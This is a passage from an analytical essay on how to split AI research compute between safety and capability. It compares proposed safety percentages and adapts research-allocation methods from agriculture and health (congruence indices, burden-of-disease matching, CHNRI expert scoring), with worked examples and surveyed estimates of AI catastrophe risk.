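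Lifland and colleagues offer both minimums only as examples. They want the government to measure how quickly capabilities are improving and adjust the percentages accordingly. Since nobody can derive the right percentages in advance, this approach is sensible, provided the government can measure capabilities well and is willing to change the minimums in response.

Dean and Larsen propose a ceiling on capability compute instead of a minimum for safety. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI much faster than the usual rate. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting. Their number at least comes with an estimate of its effect, which critics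 can dispute.

A ceiling raises the safety share even if safety research gets only a little of the freed compute. In an example with a slightly looser limit, Dean and Larsen reduce capability research from 64 to 19 percent of a lab's compute. Of the 45 percentage points freed, 32 go to serving customers. Research with little effect on capability rises from 4 to 11 percent, and if all of it is safety research, the safety share of research compute rises from 5.9 to 37 percent. The lab then exceeds Bengio's third mostly by doing less capability research, since its safety compute less than triples.

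The difficulty of classifying research also affects a ceiling. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if their definition of capability work proves too hard to apply, regulators could stop exempting narrow safety work. Safety projects would then compete with capability projects for the same capped compute, so a rule meant to favour safety could reduce the amount of safety research.

The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) gives the most explicit derivation of a number. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where, by ptd's reading, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost.

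The threshold seems to come from comparing AI attacks with the worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl. ptd puts the damage at $700 billion for Chernobyl and $3 billion to $6 billion for the worst AI attack so far. The strongest public model at the time of that attack scored 169. If the danger doubles with every 5 points, AI attacks would match Chernobyl after about seven or eight doublings, at a score between 203 and 208. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified.

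A deeper problem with the nuclear comparison is that the 25 percent is what it turned out to cost to meet a safety standard. A regulator tells a power company how safe its plant must be, and the company pays for whatever containment and backup cooling that takes. Engineers also know how to build a containment vessel, while much AI safety research is an attempt to find out what would work. Spending the same percentage on that research therefore gives no assurance of the same safety. ptd doesn't claim that 25 percent would be enough, but defends it as a demand that companies might accept and that would set a precedent for stricter demands.

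The table compares the targets as shares of research. For proposals that set their target as a share of all compute, the last column shows how much the resulting share of research depends on how the rest of the compute is used.

| Target | What the percentage covers | Reason for the number | Safety share of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, over four years | Importance of the problem | Depends on the reading and on growth |
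| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third of AI research budgets | Comparable with capability funding | At least 33% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | At least 25% of all compute, with 70% for customers | Example, for adjustment later | At least 83% |
| Dean and Larsen, 2026 | At most 15% of all compute for capability | Estimated delay of a year | 37% in their example with 19% for capability |
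| ptd, 2026 | 25% of compute at an ECI score of 205 | Safety's share of nuclear capital costs | 45% if Gan's reference lab takes the extra from capability |

### Should the percentage stay fixed?

Gan's model gives some support for committing to a percentage early. In the model, a lab choosing among constant shares loses little by choosing before it knows how well safety research works, unless safety work also advances capability. That exception matters because some safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, do advance capability. Gan compares constant shares only with one another, so the result doesn't show that a constant share is better than one that rises with the danger.

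Lifland distinguishes a limit that applies throughout, such as a 10 percent cap on compute for AI research and development, from one that takes effect only under some condition. IFP, a think tank in Washington, prefers conditional limits. It proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for them. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources from that work into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely. A conditional rule avoids restricting companies before caution is necessary. But somebody must measure the risk in time, and companies have an interest in staying just under the threshold.

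Companies can also make promises without using a percentage. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team and delay the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. (Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training.) An auditor can check either promise without first agreeing on a total to measure it against.

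How much the move changes the safety share depends on the rest of the company. In the invented lab of 1,000 researchers from the previous section, moving 100 people from capability to safety raises safety's share of staff from 15 to 25 percent. Its share of compute rises only from 5.6 to 10 percent if each safety researcher still uses a third as much compute as a capability researcher. The delay may also achieve less than it seems to. Lifland argues that if a company postpones training but keeps improving its software, the unused improvements pile up and could produce a burst of progress when training resumes.

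A target in any unit needs a stated base, a period and someone outside the company to check it. OpenAI's pledge had an unclear timetable and no outside check, and its base soon became relatively small as the company grew. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies report their compute figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53, a California law, requires, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement carries liability. Disclosure would make a percentage harder to ignore, but it would not show that the percentage was right.

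### Value of output

Congruence at least gives a funder a reason for each number, because each area's share of the budget matches its share of the value of output. If a country's maize crop is worth twice as much as its cassava crop, maize research gets twice as much money, and research intensity is the same for both. The economists Boyce and Evenson proposed an index in 1975 to measure how closely a budget follows the rule:

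$$CI = 1 - \sum_i (S_i - R_i)^2$$

Here $S_i$ is area $i$'s share of the value of output and $R_i$ is its share of research spending. Suppose maize, cassava and beans make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of the value of a country's crops, and receive 80, 15 and 5 percent of its research money. The gaps are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Their squares add up to 0.065, so the index is 0.935, where 1 is a perfect match.

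Because the index squares the gaps, small mismatches lower the score very little, even when they matter a great deal to the area concerned. Cassava and beans each get half of what the rule would give them, yet the country still scores above 0.9.

With only two areas, the gap between an area's share of value and its share of research is the same size for both, so the formula reduces to $1 - 2(S - R)^2$, where $S$ and $R$ are safety's shares of value and of research. At the starting split, $R$ is 0.06, so the result depends only on how much of AI's value a funder credits to safety.

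| Safety's share of the value of AI | Index at the starting split | Safety share under congruence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.993 | 0% |
| 6% | 1.000 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.961 | 20% |
| 33% | 0.851 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.613 | 50% |

If a funder credits all the market value to capability because customers pay for what a model can do, the starting split gets a nearly perfect score of 0.993. It falls short only because it gives safety slightly too much, so a lab could reach a perfect score by closing its safety teams.

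This absurd result comes from using market value. Safety research mainly produces a lower chance of disaster, which benefits everyone, including people who have never used an AI model. No company can charge them all for it, so it barely appears in anyone's revenue. Agricultural economists advise governments to concentrate public research money where the benefit to society is high and the private return is low. A government that followed congruence with market prices would do roughly the reverse.

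Safety research has some market output. Businesses pay for models that follow instructions and don't insult their customers, which is partly a result of safety work. How much of the revenue to credit to safety is a matter of convention. If a model would be unsellable without safety work, and also without capability work, then removing either loses all the revenue, and all of it could equally be credited to either. A car's price can't be divided between the engine and the brakes for the same reason. One convention is to split the value evenly, which lowers the index to 0.61 and raises safety's recommended share to half. The rule can therefore recommend anything from nothing to half the budget, depending on the convention, without any change in the facts about AI.

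Even with a good measure of value, congruence leaves out most of what determines whether research pays. A fuller index that agricultural economists use for ranking programmes is

$$N_i = A_i \, p_i \, Y_i \, \frac{V_i}{R_i}$$

where $A_i$ is the highest share of farmers likely to adopt the results, $p_i$ the chance that the research succeeds, $Y_i$ the expected gain in yield if it does, $V_i$ the value of the crop and $R_i$ now the amount spent on research. Congruence uses only the last fraction. Take two crops worth 100 million dollars each, with a million dollars of research on each and a possible yield gain of 10 percent. One project has a 50 percent chance of success and 80 percent of farmers would adopt the result. For the other, the figures are 10 and 40 percent. The index is 4 for the first and 0.4 for the second, but congruence would fund them equally.

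The missing terms are just as important for AI. A safety technique protects nobody if it fails, or if no frontier lab adopts it because it makes models slower. Capability research is more likely to be adopted, since a company that finds a way to make its model better will usually want to use it.

Congruence also leaves out how quickly returns diminish, though it still gives the best split in one special case, where each doubling of research spending adds the same percentage to the value of output in every field. The benefit of spending $x_i$ is then $k V_i \ln x_i$, with the same $k$ for every field, and the last dollar yields $k V_i / x_i$. Setting these yields equal across fields makes $x_i$ proportional to $V_i$, which is the congruence rule. If the fields differ in $k$, the best spending is proportional to $k_i V_i$. For example, if safety is credited with 6 percent of the value, and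 each doubling of safety research adds three times the percentage that a doubling of capability research adds, safety's best share would be 16 percent.

Economists therefore use congruence mainly to find areas whose share of research looks out of line with their value. If an area gets unusually little research for its value, there may be a good explanation, such as poor prospects of success, or more funding may be worthwhile. Some versions first multiply each area's value by the expected progress of the research or by the number of poor people who depend on the crop. No such weight can justify spending on AI safety if its value is counted as zero. If safety had 1 percent of the value, it would need a weight of a little over 6 to justify its present 6 percent share. A funder who wants to use proportions has to count the harm that safety research might prevent, much as health funders allocate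 money according to the burden of disease.

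## Matching research money to the burden of harm

Health researchers usually measure harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost. A disease's total is the number of years people lose by dying of it before a reference age, plus the number of years people live with it multiplied by a weight for how disabling it is. With a reference age of 85, a child who dies of malaria at 5 adds 80 DALYs. An adult who has back pain for ten years adds one, if the weight for back pain is 0.1.

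Burden matching works like congruence, but it allocates research money in proportion to harm instead of the value of output. A disease that causes 5 percent of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) gets 5 percent of the research money. The philosopher Philip Kitcher and his collaborators call this the fair-share principle. In a passage quoted in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* (Wang 2026), Kitcher wants scientists to study each disease "according to its contribution to the total suffering caused by disease", leaving aside how tractable each one is.

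### The 10/90 gap

The best-known complaint that research ignores the burden of disease is the "10/90 gap", which goes back to the Commission on Health Research for Development in 1990. *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed* (Viergever, 2013) reports the Commission's finding that less than 10 percent of the world's health research money went to the problems of developing countries, which had more than 90 percent of preventable mortality. The Global Forum for Health Research later broadened the claim. *The 10/90 Gap*, a letter Jupp wrote on the Forum's behalf, states that less than 10 percent of 73 billion dollars a year went to 90 percent of the world's health problems.

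A heart patient in Lagos counts towards a developing country's disease burden but may benefit from heart research done in Boston. Stevens (2004), in *Diseases of poverty and the 10/90 Gap*, a paper from a free-market think tank, made this point the centre of his criticism of the 10/90 gap. He pointed out that cancer, heart disease and other non-communicable illnesses already made up over 60 percent of the global burden, and that tropical diseases caused only 0.5 percent of deaths in the poor countries with the highest mortality. Existing medicines could have prevented most of the other deaths from diseases of poverty, but patients lacked access to them.

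Stevens is right that the broad version of the claim is misleading, but his argument doesn't show that funders divide their money well, even among the diseases of poor countries. Viergever compares 2011 research funding with the global burden of each disease and finds that funders spent about $12 per DALY on tuberculosis, $2 on diarrhoeal diseases and 10 cents on rheumatic fever. Leprosy got $1,400 per DALY, mainly because it causes so few DALYs.

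### Whether funders follow the burden

In 1999, Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe published the first major test of whether research funding matches the burden of disease. They compared what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on 29 conditions in 1996 with several measures of the harm each condition did. The number of people with a disease had no relation to its funding, and the number of deaths had a weak one. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) predicted funding best, but explained 39 percent of the variation. AIDS and breast cancer were among the conditions that received much more than their DALYs predicted.

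Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the test with 2006 funding for the same number of conditions, and the share of funding variation explained by burden fell to 33 percent. AIDS received about 2.5 billion dollars more than its burden predicted, and depression received 719 million less. Adding the revenue of each disease's charities as a predictor raised the share to 41 percent, which fits the common suspicion that well-organised patients attract research money.

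In 2021, the three researchers from the 1999 study returned to the question with Jeromie Ballreich in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, which covered 46 diseases. Disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), explained 29 percent of the variation in 2019 funding. A disease with twice the burden of another typically received about 46 percent more money, whereas matching funding to burden would have given it 100 percent more. The NIH had mostly kept its earlier split. Funding in 2008 explained 88 percent of the variation, and once that was taken into account, burden had no statistically significant effect. Drug use disorders' share of the US burden rose by 58 percent between 2008 and 2019, but their funding rose by only 25 percent.

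Funding for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias more than quadrupled while their share of the burden rose by about 4 percent. Carter and Gevorkian (2024) attribute a recent weakening of the link between burden and funding to the new Alzheimer's money. Across 27 diseases, they find that burden explains less than 3 percent of the variation in funding. The large gap between that figure and Ballreich's 29 percent suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of diseases and statistical method, though burden falls far short of fully explaining funding in every version of the test.

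In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) compared research with disease burden worldwide. They used a language model to help link 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 to 16 categories of disease, then measured how far each year's distribution of papers differed from its distribution of DALYs. The mismatch fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because infectious diseases declined in poor countries, which moved the burden towards the existing research. When they recalculated the mismatch with every disease's share of papers frozen at its 1999 level, it fell almost exactly as much. They found no sign of research following the burden, even allowing for a lag of ten years.

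In *Burden of Disease and NIH Funding Priorities*, NIH officials Wolinetz and Rockey argue that a mismatch between funding and burden doesn't prove a mistake, because some fields offer better prospects for progress than others and much basic research doesn't belong to any single disease. This is a fair defence of departing from the rule, but a weaker one of keeping nearly the same split for eleven years. As Ballreich and colleagues note, it would be surprising if the diseases where research was most promising in 2008 were still the most promising in 2019.

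### An expected burden for AI

Nobody has died in a global AI catastrophe, so a funder who matched money to recorded deaths would spend nothing on preventing one. The funder could instead use expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. If each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people has a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe over the next ten years, the expected toll is about 82 million deaths, or 8.2 million a year.

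Capability research needs a burden as well. More capable AI might help to cure diseases and prevent accidents, so the most generous assumption is that it addresses every death that happens now, about 62 million a year. Safety's share of the budget is then

$$\frac{pN/10}{pN/10 + M}$$

where $p$ is the probability of catastrophe over ten years, $N$ is the world's population and $M$ is the number of deaths a year at present.

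| Chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | Expected deaths a year | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 82,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 820,000 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 8.2 million | 12% |
| 5% | 41 million | 40% |
| 10% | 82 million | 57% |
| 50% | 410 million | 87% |

Under this rule, the right share for safety depends on the probability of catastrophe. The starting split of 6 percent is correct if that probability is about 0.5 percent over ten years, and the one-third of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues requested is correct if it is about 3.8 percent.

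Measuring the burden in years of life makes less difference. A catastrophe would kill people of all ages, while most people who die today are old. If the average person alive has 45 years left and the average death today takes away 25, safety's share at a 1 percent risk rises from 12 to 19 percent. But DALYs also include illness that doesn't kill, and nearly all of that falls on the capability side. If such illness takes away 900 million years of healthy life a year, safety's share falls back to 13 percent.

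### How far the estimates spread

Experts disagree about the probability by far more than a factor of ten. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. The models typically answered about 10 percent, but this is hardly independent evidence, because they learned from what people have written.

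The survey question doesn't specify a time period, which makes the answers hard to use. If the researchers' 5 percent estimate covers a century of steady risk, it implies a risk of about 0.5 percent over ten years and a safety share of 6 percent. If all of the risk falls within the next ten years, the share is 40 percent. The question also counts disempowerment, which might leave everybody alive.

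People who work on AI often give higher numbers. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and 20 percent from Bengio for a catastrophic outcome. The highest figures are in the notes to a sceptical essay, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026).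 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 percent with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

Forecasters tend to be less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a 0.38 percent chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer survey, from May and June 2026, which asked AI experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Assuming slow progress up to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08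 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, with AI able to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

The next table shows some of these estimates converted into chances over ten years, assuming the risk is the same every year. For the 2026 survey, the lower share applies if the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, and the higher share applies if it kills everyone.

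| Estimate | Chance over ten years | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Median AI expert, 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | 5% |
| Median expert, 2026, slow progress: 1% by 2050 | 0.4% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Median expert, 2026, rapid progress: 5% by 2050 | 2% | 3% to 21% |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science, 2026 | Over 10% | Over 57% |

It is hard to know whose estimates to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Safety researchers know the technology better, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. Self-selection can have a large effect. People who came to a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent before it began.

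Shendruk argues that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is largely true, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count. But a funder who refuses to name a probability still relies on one. Under this rule, anyone who is content with a 6 percent share is acting as if the chance of a catastrophe were about 0.5 percent over ten years.

Expected deaths depend on the average probability, so a funder who can't choose between the estimates should average them, weighting each by how likely it seems to be right. High estimates dominate such an average. A funder who gives equal weight to 0.05 percent and 10 percent should use 5 percent, which implies a safety share of 40 percent. One who is nine times as confident in the lower figure should still use about 1 percent, which implies a share of 12 percent. If burden matching is the right rule, a funder who thinks the pessimists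 are probably wrong can still have good reason to spend twice the present share on safety.

### What research can do about the burden

Like congruence, burden matching does not account for how much research would help. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent over ten years, and doubling safety research would cut that risk by 10 percent, saving 820,000 expected lives a year. Suppose also that doubling capability research would cut present deaths by 1 percent, saving 620,000 lives a year. At the starting split, doubling capability research takes nearly 16 times as much compute as doubling safety research, so each extra unit of compute saves about 21 times as many lives if it goes to safety. If doubling safety research cut the risk by only 0.5 percent, extra compute would save about as many lives in either field, but burden matching would still give safety 12 percent.

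The mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This figure depends on how much the work lowers the risk, not on how large the risk was to start with. But the reduction is even harder to estimate than the risk.

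Defenders of burden matching can reply that research can't save more lives than a problem takes, so a large burden at least shows where large gains are possible. Kitcher also explicitly sets tractability aside, so the principle is meant for problems that are about equally easy to solve. Wang answers that cost matters too, because some research is feasible but so expensive that the money would do more good elsewhere.

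Stevens's point about access also applies here, because existing methods could prevent an estimated 91 percent of malaria and 88 percent of diarrhoea in children. Better AI models would therefore contribute little to ending those deaths unless they also improved delivery. If funders count only half of present deaths toward capability research's share, safety's share at a 1 percent risk rises from 12 to 21 percent.

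### Threats that have no record

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how research responds when money follows recorded harm. In 2019, respiratory infections and tuberculosis accounted for about 8 percent of the world's DALYs and 3 percent of disease research papers. By 2021, their share of the burden had doubled to 16 percent and their share of papers had roughly quadrupled, according to Schmallenbach and colleagues. Scientists changed direction quickly, but only after the disease had spread around the world. Some critics worried that moving so many researchers to COVID-19 would deprive other fields of expertise.

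Pandemic preparedness therefore needs funding before the new disease has killed anyone. Wolinetz and Rockey make a similar point about Ebola, whose recorded burden would have been much larger if health workers had not contained it. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to redirect the research. Funders can make up for the missing record by using expected deaths, but they then have to rely on the forecasts above.

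The rule could cut funding for safety research because the research worked. If safety research reduced the risk from 1 to 0.1 percent, the rule would cut safety's share from 12 to 1.3 percent, even if the risk stayed low only because the research continued. A funder could avoid this by estimating what the risk would be without the research, but that estimate would also be speculative.

### Certain deaths and unlikely ones

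A funder who compares harms by expected deaths would count 8.2 million certain deaths a year for ten years as equal to a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Many people would say the second is worse, because humanity would recover from the first but not from extinction, which would also prevent all future generations from existing. Others would rather prevent the certain deaths, since there is a 99 percent chance that money spent on preventing the catastrophe would save nobody.

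Health ethics is of limited help with this choice. Wang notes that back and neck pain are so common that they cause almost as many DALYs as malaria and tuberculosis together (3.37 versus 3.8 percent of the global total in 2019). The philosopher Joseph Millum would give extra weight to the people who are worst off, which favours malaria. But someone who dies in an AI catastrophe is no worse off than someone of the same age who dies of malaria. The difference is how many people die together, which Millum's weighting doesn't address.

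A funder who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths can give more weight to each expected death from extinction. Counting each one ten times has the same effect as a tenfold higher probability, so a 1 percent risk would justify a safety share of 57 percent. A funder can't determine from the burden data whether ten is the right weight.

### The harm AI does already

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries. Asked an open question about what worried them most, the majority did not name an existential threat. Present harms have the advantage that researchers can count them.

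Measured in deaths, though, present harms hardly affect the calculation. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Even one event a year with 50 deaths would add very little to the 820,000 expected deaths a year from a 0.1 percent risk of extinction.

The larger present harms are nonfatal. The FBI recorded nearly 21 billion dollars in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expected losses to reach 46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and 70 billion if it is rapid. The same experts saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. DALYs don't measure stolen savings or lost political freedom.

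Even when counting only deaths, a funder has to decide which ones to attribute to AI. Wang criticises burden statistics for recording the immediate cause of an illness but not the conditions behind it. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, for example, health statistics would record the victims under infectious disease. Experts in the 2026 survey disagreed about how closely AI is linked to other dangers. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI in a world of rapid progress, and about 30 percent in a world of slow progress. A funder who counts only deaths caused directly by AI will therefore calculate a lower safety share than one who also counts deaths from the wars and epidemics that AI makes more likely.

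## Scoring research options with expert panels

Congruence and burden matching both leave out whether research is likely to work. Future research has no results to judge by, so a funder who wants to consider this has to ask people who know the field, and scoring is a formal way to do that.

### Weighted scoring in agriculture

Economists first scored public agricultural research programmes in the United States in the 1960s, and research systems in Peru, Kenya, Bangladesh and many other countries later adopted the method. Alston and colleagues, who carried out some of these scoring studies, describe how a fairly careful one works.

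The funder begins by stating its objectives, such as raising average incomes or helping small farmers. Analysts list the programmes to compare and sometimes shorten the list. A 1986 study in Ecuador, for example, began with 109 commodities and kept 44. The analysts then choose measurable criteria to represent the objectives, such as the value of a crop or the number of small farms that grow it. Scientists and officials score every programme on every criterion. The analysts multiply the scores by weights, add them up, rank the programmes by their totals and review the ranking with the funder.

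The weights should express what the funder cares about. To find them, analysts can ask each official to give 100 points to the well-being of the average citizen and then extra points to other objectives. An official who adds 30 points for small farms in the mountains and 20 for steadier farm incomes has given 150 points in all, so the weights are 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. The analysts can show the officials the group's average and let them revise their points, repeating this until everyone is satisfied. (Researchers call this a Delphi procedure.)

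### Where the totals mislead

Alston and colleagues think that most scoring studies, including some of their own, broke basic economic principles. A common mistake is double counting. Advisers to the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, a network of research centres, scored both the value of production and the amount of usable land. The two are highly correlated, so programmes that scored well on one usually gained again on the other. An AI panel could easily make the same mistake. Scoring "commercial value" and "productivity gains" separately would credit capability research twice for much the same benefit, and scoring "loss of human control" and "risk of extinction" separately would do the same for safety research.

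Another mistake is to add the chance of success, the adoption rate and the gain in yield. They should be multiplied, as in the fuller index described earlier. Research with no chance of success is worthless, but adding the scores would still give it full credit for adoption and gain.

The least obvious problem is that the units of measurement can matter more than the weights. Alston and colleagues show this with three invented programmes, for which the funder gives efficiency a weight of 0.5, benefits to a poor region 0.3 and small farms 0.2. Analysts can measure the importance of small farms by their share of the crop or by the number of small farmers who grow it.

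| Programme | Efficiency | Benefit to the region | Small farms' share of the crop | Number of small farmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 0.1 | 200 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 0.3 | 1,000 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 10,000 |

The same weights then produce four different rankings:

| How analysts treat the criteria | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the small farms' share | 11.5 | 10.6 | 7.5 | A, B, C |
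| Use the number of small farmers | 51.5 | 210.5 | 2,007.4 | C, B, A |
| Use the share, and divide each criterion by its total | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 | B, C, A |
| Replace each figure with its rank, 3 being best | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | B, A, C |

When analysts count farmers in thousands, the small-farm criterion has far more influence than the others, even though it has the lowest weight. Rescaling helps, but criteria on which the programmes differ widely still have more influence than those on which they are similar.

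Officials therefore can't sensibly choose weights for the criteria in advance. Alston and colleagues suggest starting with all the weight on efficiency and showing the funder how the ranking changes as weight shifts to other objectives. They admit that it is circular to choose weights by looking at the resulting rankings. A funder that does this may understand its own values better, but it learns little about the research.

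Their general advice is to score sparingly. Unless the scores at least roughly approximate economic gains, they prefer an informal but structured discussion.

### The CHNRI method

Health researchers were more enthusiastic. Rudan (2025) recounts in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* that he led the method's development in 2005 and 2006, with World Bank money and advice from 26 experts. They wanted a procedure that could handle endless possible research ideas and unpredictable results, and that scientists would accept even when their own preferred ideas were not chosen.

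According to Rudan, the organisers of an exercise should first specify the population, the disease burden, the geographic area, the time scale and how much risk the funder will take. Among the first 50 exercises, those looking about ten years ahead tended to favour research on delivering existing treatments, while those looking 20 or 30 years ahead gave more priority to new ones. A funder who expects dangerous AI systems within three years would similarly favour safety work that labs can use at once, such as monitoring, over basic theory.

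The organisers then choose criteria. The five standard ones follow an idea from the laboratory to the patient:

- **Answerability:** whether researchers could answer the question.
- **Effectiveness:** whether the answer would lead to a treatment or policy that works.
- **Deliverability:** whether people could afford, deliver and sustain it.
- **Burden reduction:** how much of the disease burden it could remove at most.
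- **Equity:** whether it would make health fairer.

Next, dozens of experts each propose a few research ideas. To avoid gaps, the organisers look for ideas of four types: describing a problem, delivering existing treatments, improving them and discovering new ones. They merge duplicates, which typically leaves 100 to 200 options.

The experts then answer yes or no for each option on each criterion, and leave blank any they don't know enough to judge. Some exercises also allow an "informed maybe". With yes-or-no answers, an option's score on a criterion is the percentage who said yes, and its priority score, from 0 to 100, is the average of those scores. Funders, patients or the public can weight the criteria before the organisers take the average.

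The scores, which Rudan describes as measuring "collective optimism", are easy to mistake for probabilities. If every expert thinks an idea has a 60 percent chance of working, they may all say yes, and the idea would then score 100.

Organisers also report how far the experts agree. A simple measure is the share who gave the most common answer. When experts can only say yes or no, this share follows from the score. A score of 90 or 10 means 90 percent agreement, and a score of 50 means the panel split evenly. A middling score therefore often reflects two opposing groups. Rudan reports that newer exercises use cluster analysis to look for such groups. This would be valuable in AI, where safety and capability researchers might well form them.

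Experiments give some evidence about how far to trust the scores. Researchers put questions with known numerical answers to about 200 specialists. The group's average was close to the truth in its own field, less accurate on general knowledge and "entirely inaccurate" in someone else's speciality. Other studies might find different limits, but this finding is a problem for panels comparing safety with capability research, because few people are expert in both.

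Simulations with data from past exercises also showed that rankings hardly change once about 45 to 55 knowledgeable people have scored the options. These stable rankings can still be wrong, because adding more experts won't correct a mistake they all share.

### How the method has fared

By 2016 CHNRI had become the most widely used way to set health research priorities. The first 50 exercises drew about 10,000 ideas from more than 3,000 experts, and an average of 48 people scored the options in each. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2017) found that more than two-thirds of exercises had departed from the recommended criteria, often by adding new ones such as low cost or feasibility.

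Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues report that over 75 percent of the first 50 exercises left out the weighting by stakeholders, so most rankings used the experts' priorities unadjusted. Organisers may have preferred no weights to weights from a small, unrepresentative group.

Wazny and colleagues paid 1,051 people in 73 countries to rate the importance of 15 criteria from 0 to 5. Average ratings differed significantly between regions on 13 criteria, and between people with and without a health background on 11. But the overall averages for the five standard criteria were almost identical, from 4.32 for deliverability to 4.42 for burden reduction, so weights based on them would hardly change a ranking. People who rate criteria one at a time can call all of them important. An earlier exercise in South Africa instead asked participants to divide 100 dollars among the five criteria, so giving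 more to one left less for the others.

The World Health Organization tried something similar with funders in 2009. Sixteen representatives of funding agencies were given the top ten research priorities for each of five causes of child death, and anonymously divided an imaginary $100 among those they were most likely to fund. The average sums ranged from $2.50 to $20.10. Dividing money gives a recommended amount for each option, which scoring does not. But these participants were predicting what their agencies would pay for, and their choices often differed from those of researchers.

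It is unclear whether scoring has changed which research gets funded. *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries?* (McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor, 2014) reviewed 91 priority-setting exercises, 18 percent of which used CHNRI. It found no evidence of a plan to implement the results or follow them up in 78 percent of the 91. Some organisers may have followed up without publishing it. Even so, after two decades the best evidence for CHNRI is that people like using it, and much of that evidence comes from the person who led its development.

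### Safety and capability on the five criteria

Suppose a panel scores capability and safety research as two options, using the invented figures in the table. The panel thinks capability research is likely to succeed, because companies can test whether a model has improved and will use the result if it has. It is less sure that safety research will produce techniques that work, but thinks they could prevent far more harm.

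| Criterion | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 90 | 60 |
| Effectiveness | 80 | 50 |
| Deliverability | 85 | 55 |
| Burden reduction | 40 | 90 |
| Equity | 40 | 70 |
| **Mean, all criteria equal** | **67** | **65** |
| **Mean, burden reduction counted twice** | **62.5** | **69.2** |

With equal weights, capability research ranks narrowly ahead of safety research, by 2 points. Safety ranks first if burden reduction gets more than 1.2 times the weight of each other criterion, as it would if the funder counted it twice. The method doesn't include a way to judge whether 1.2 is too much. The public ratings that Wazny and colleagues collected wouldn't settle this either. Used as weights, they would only reduce capability's lead to 1.8 points.

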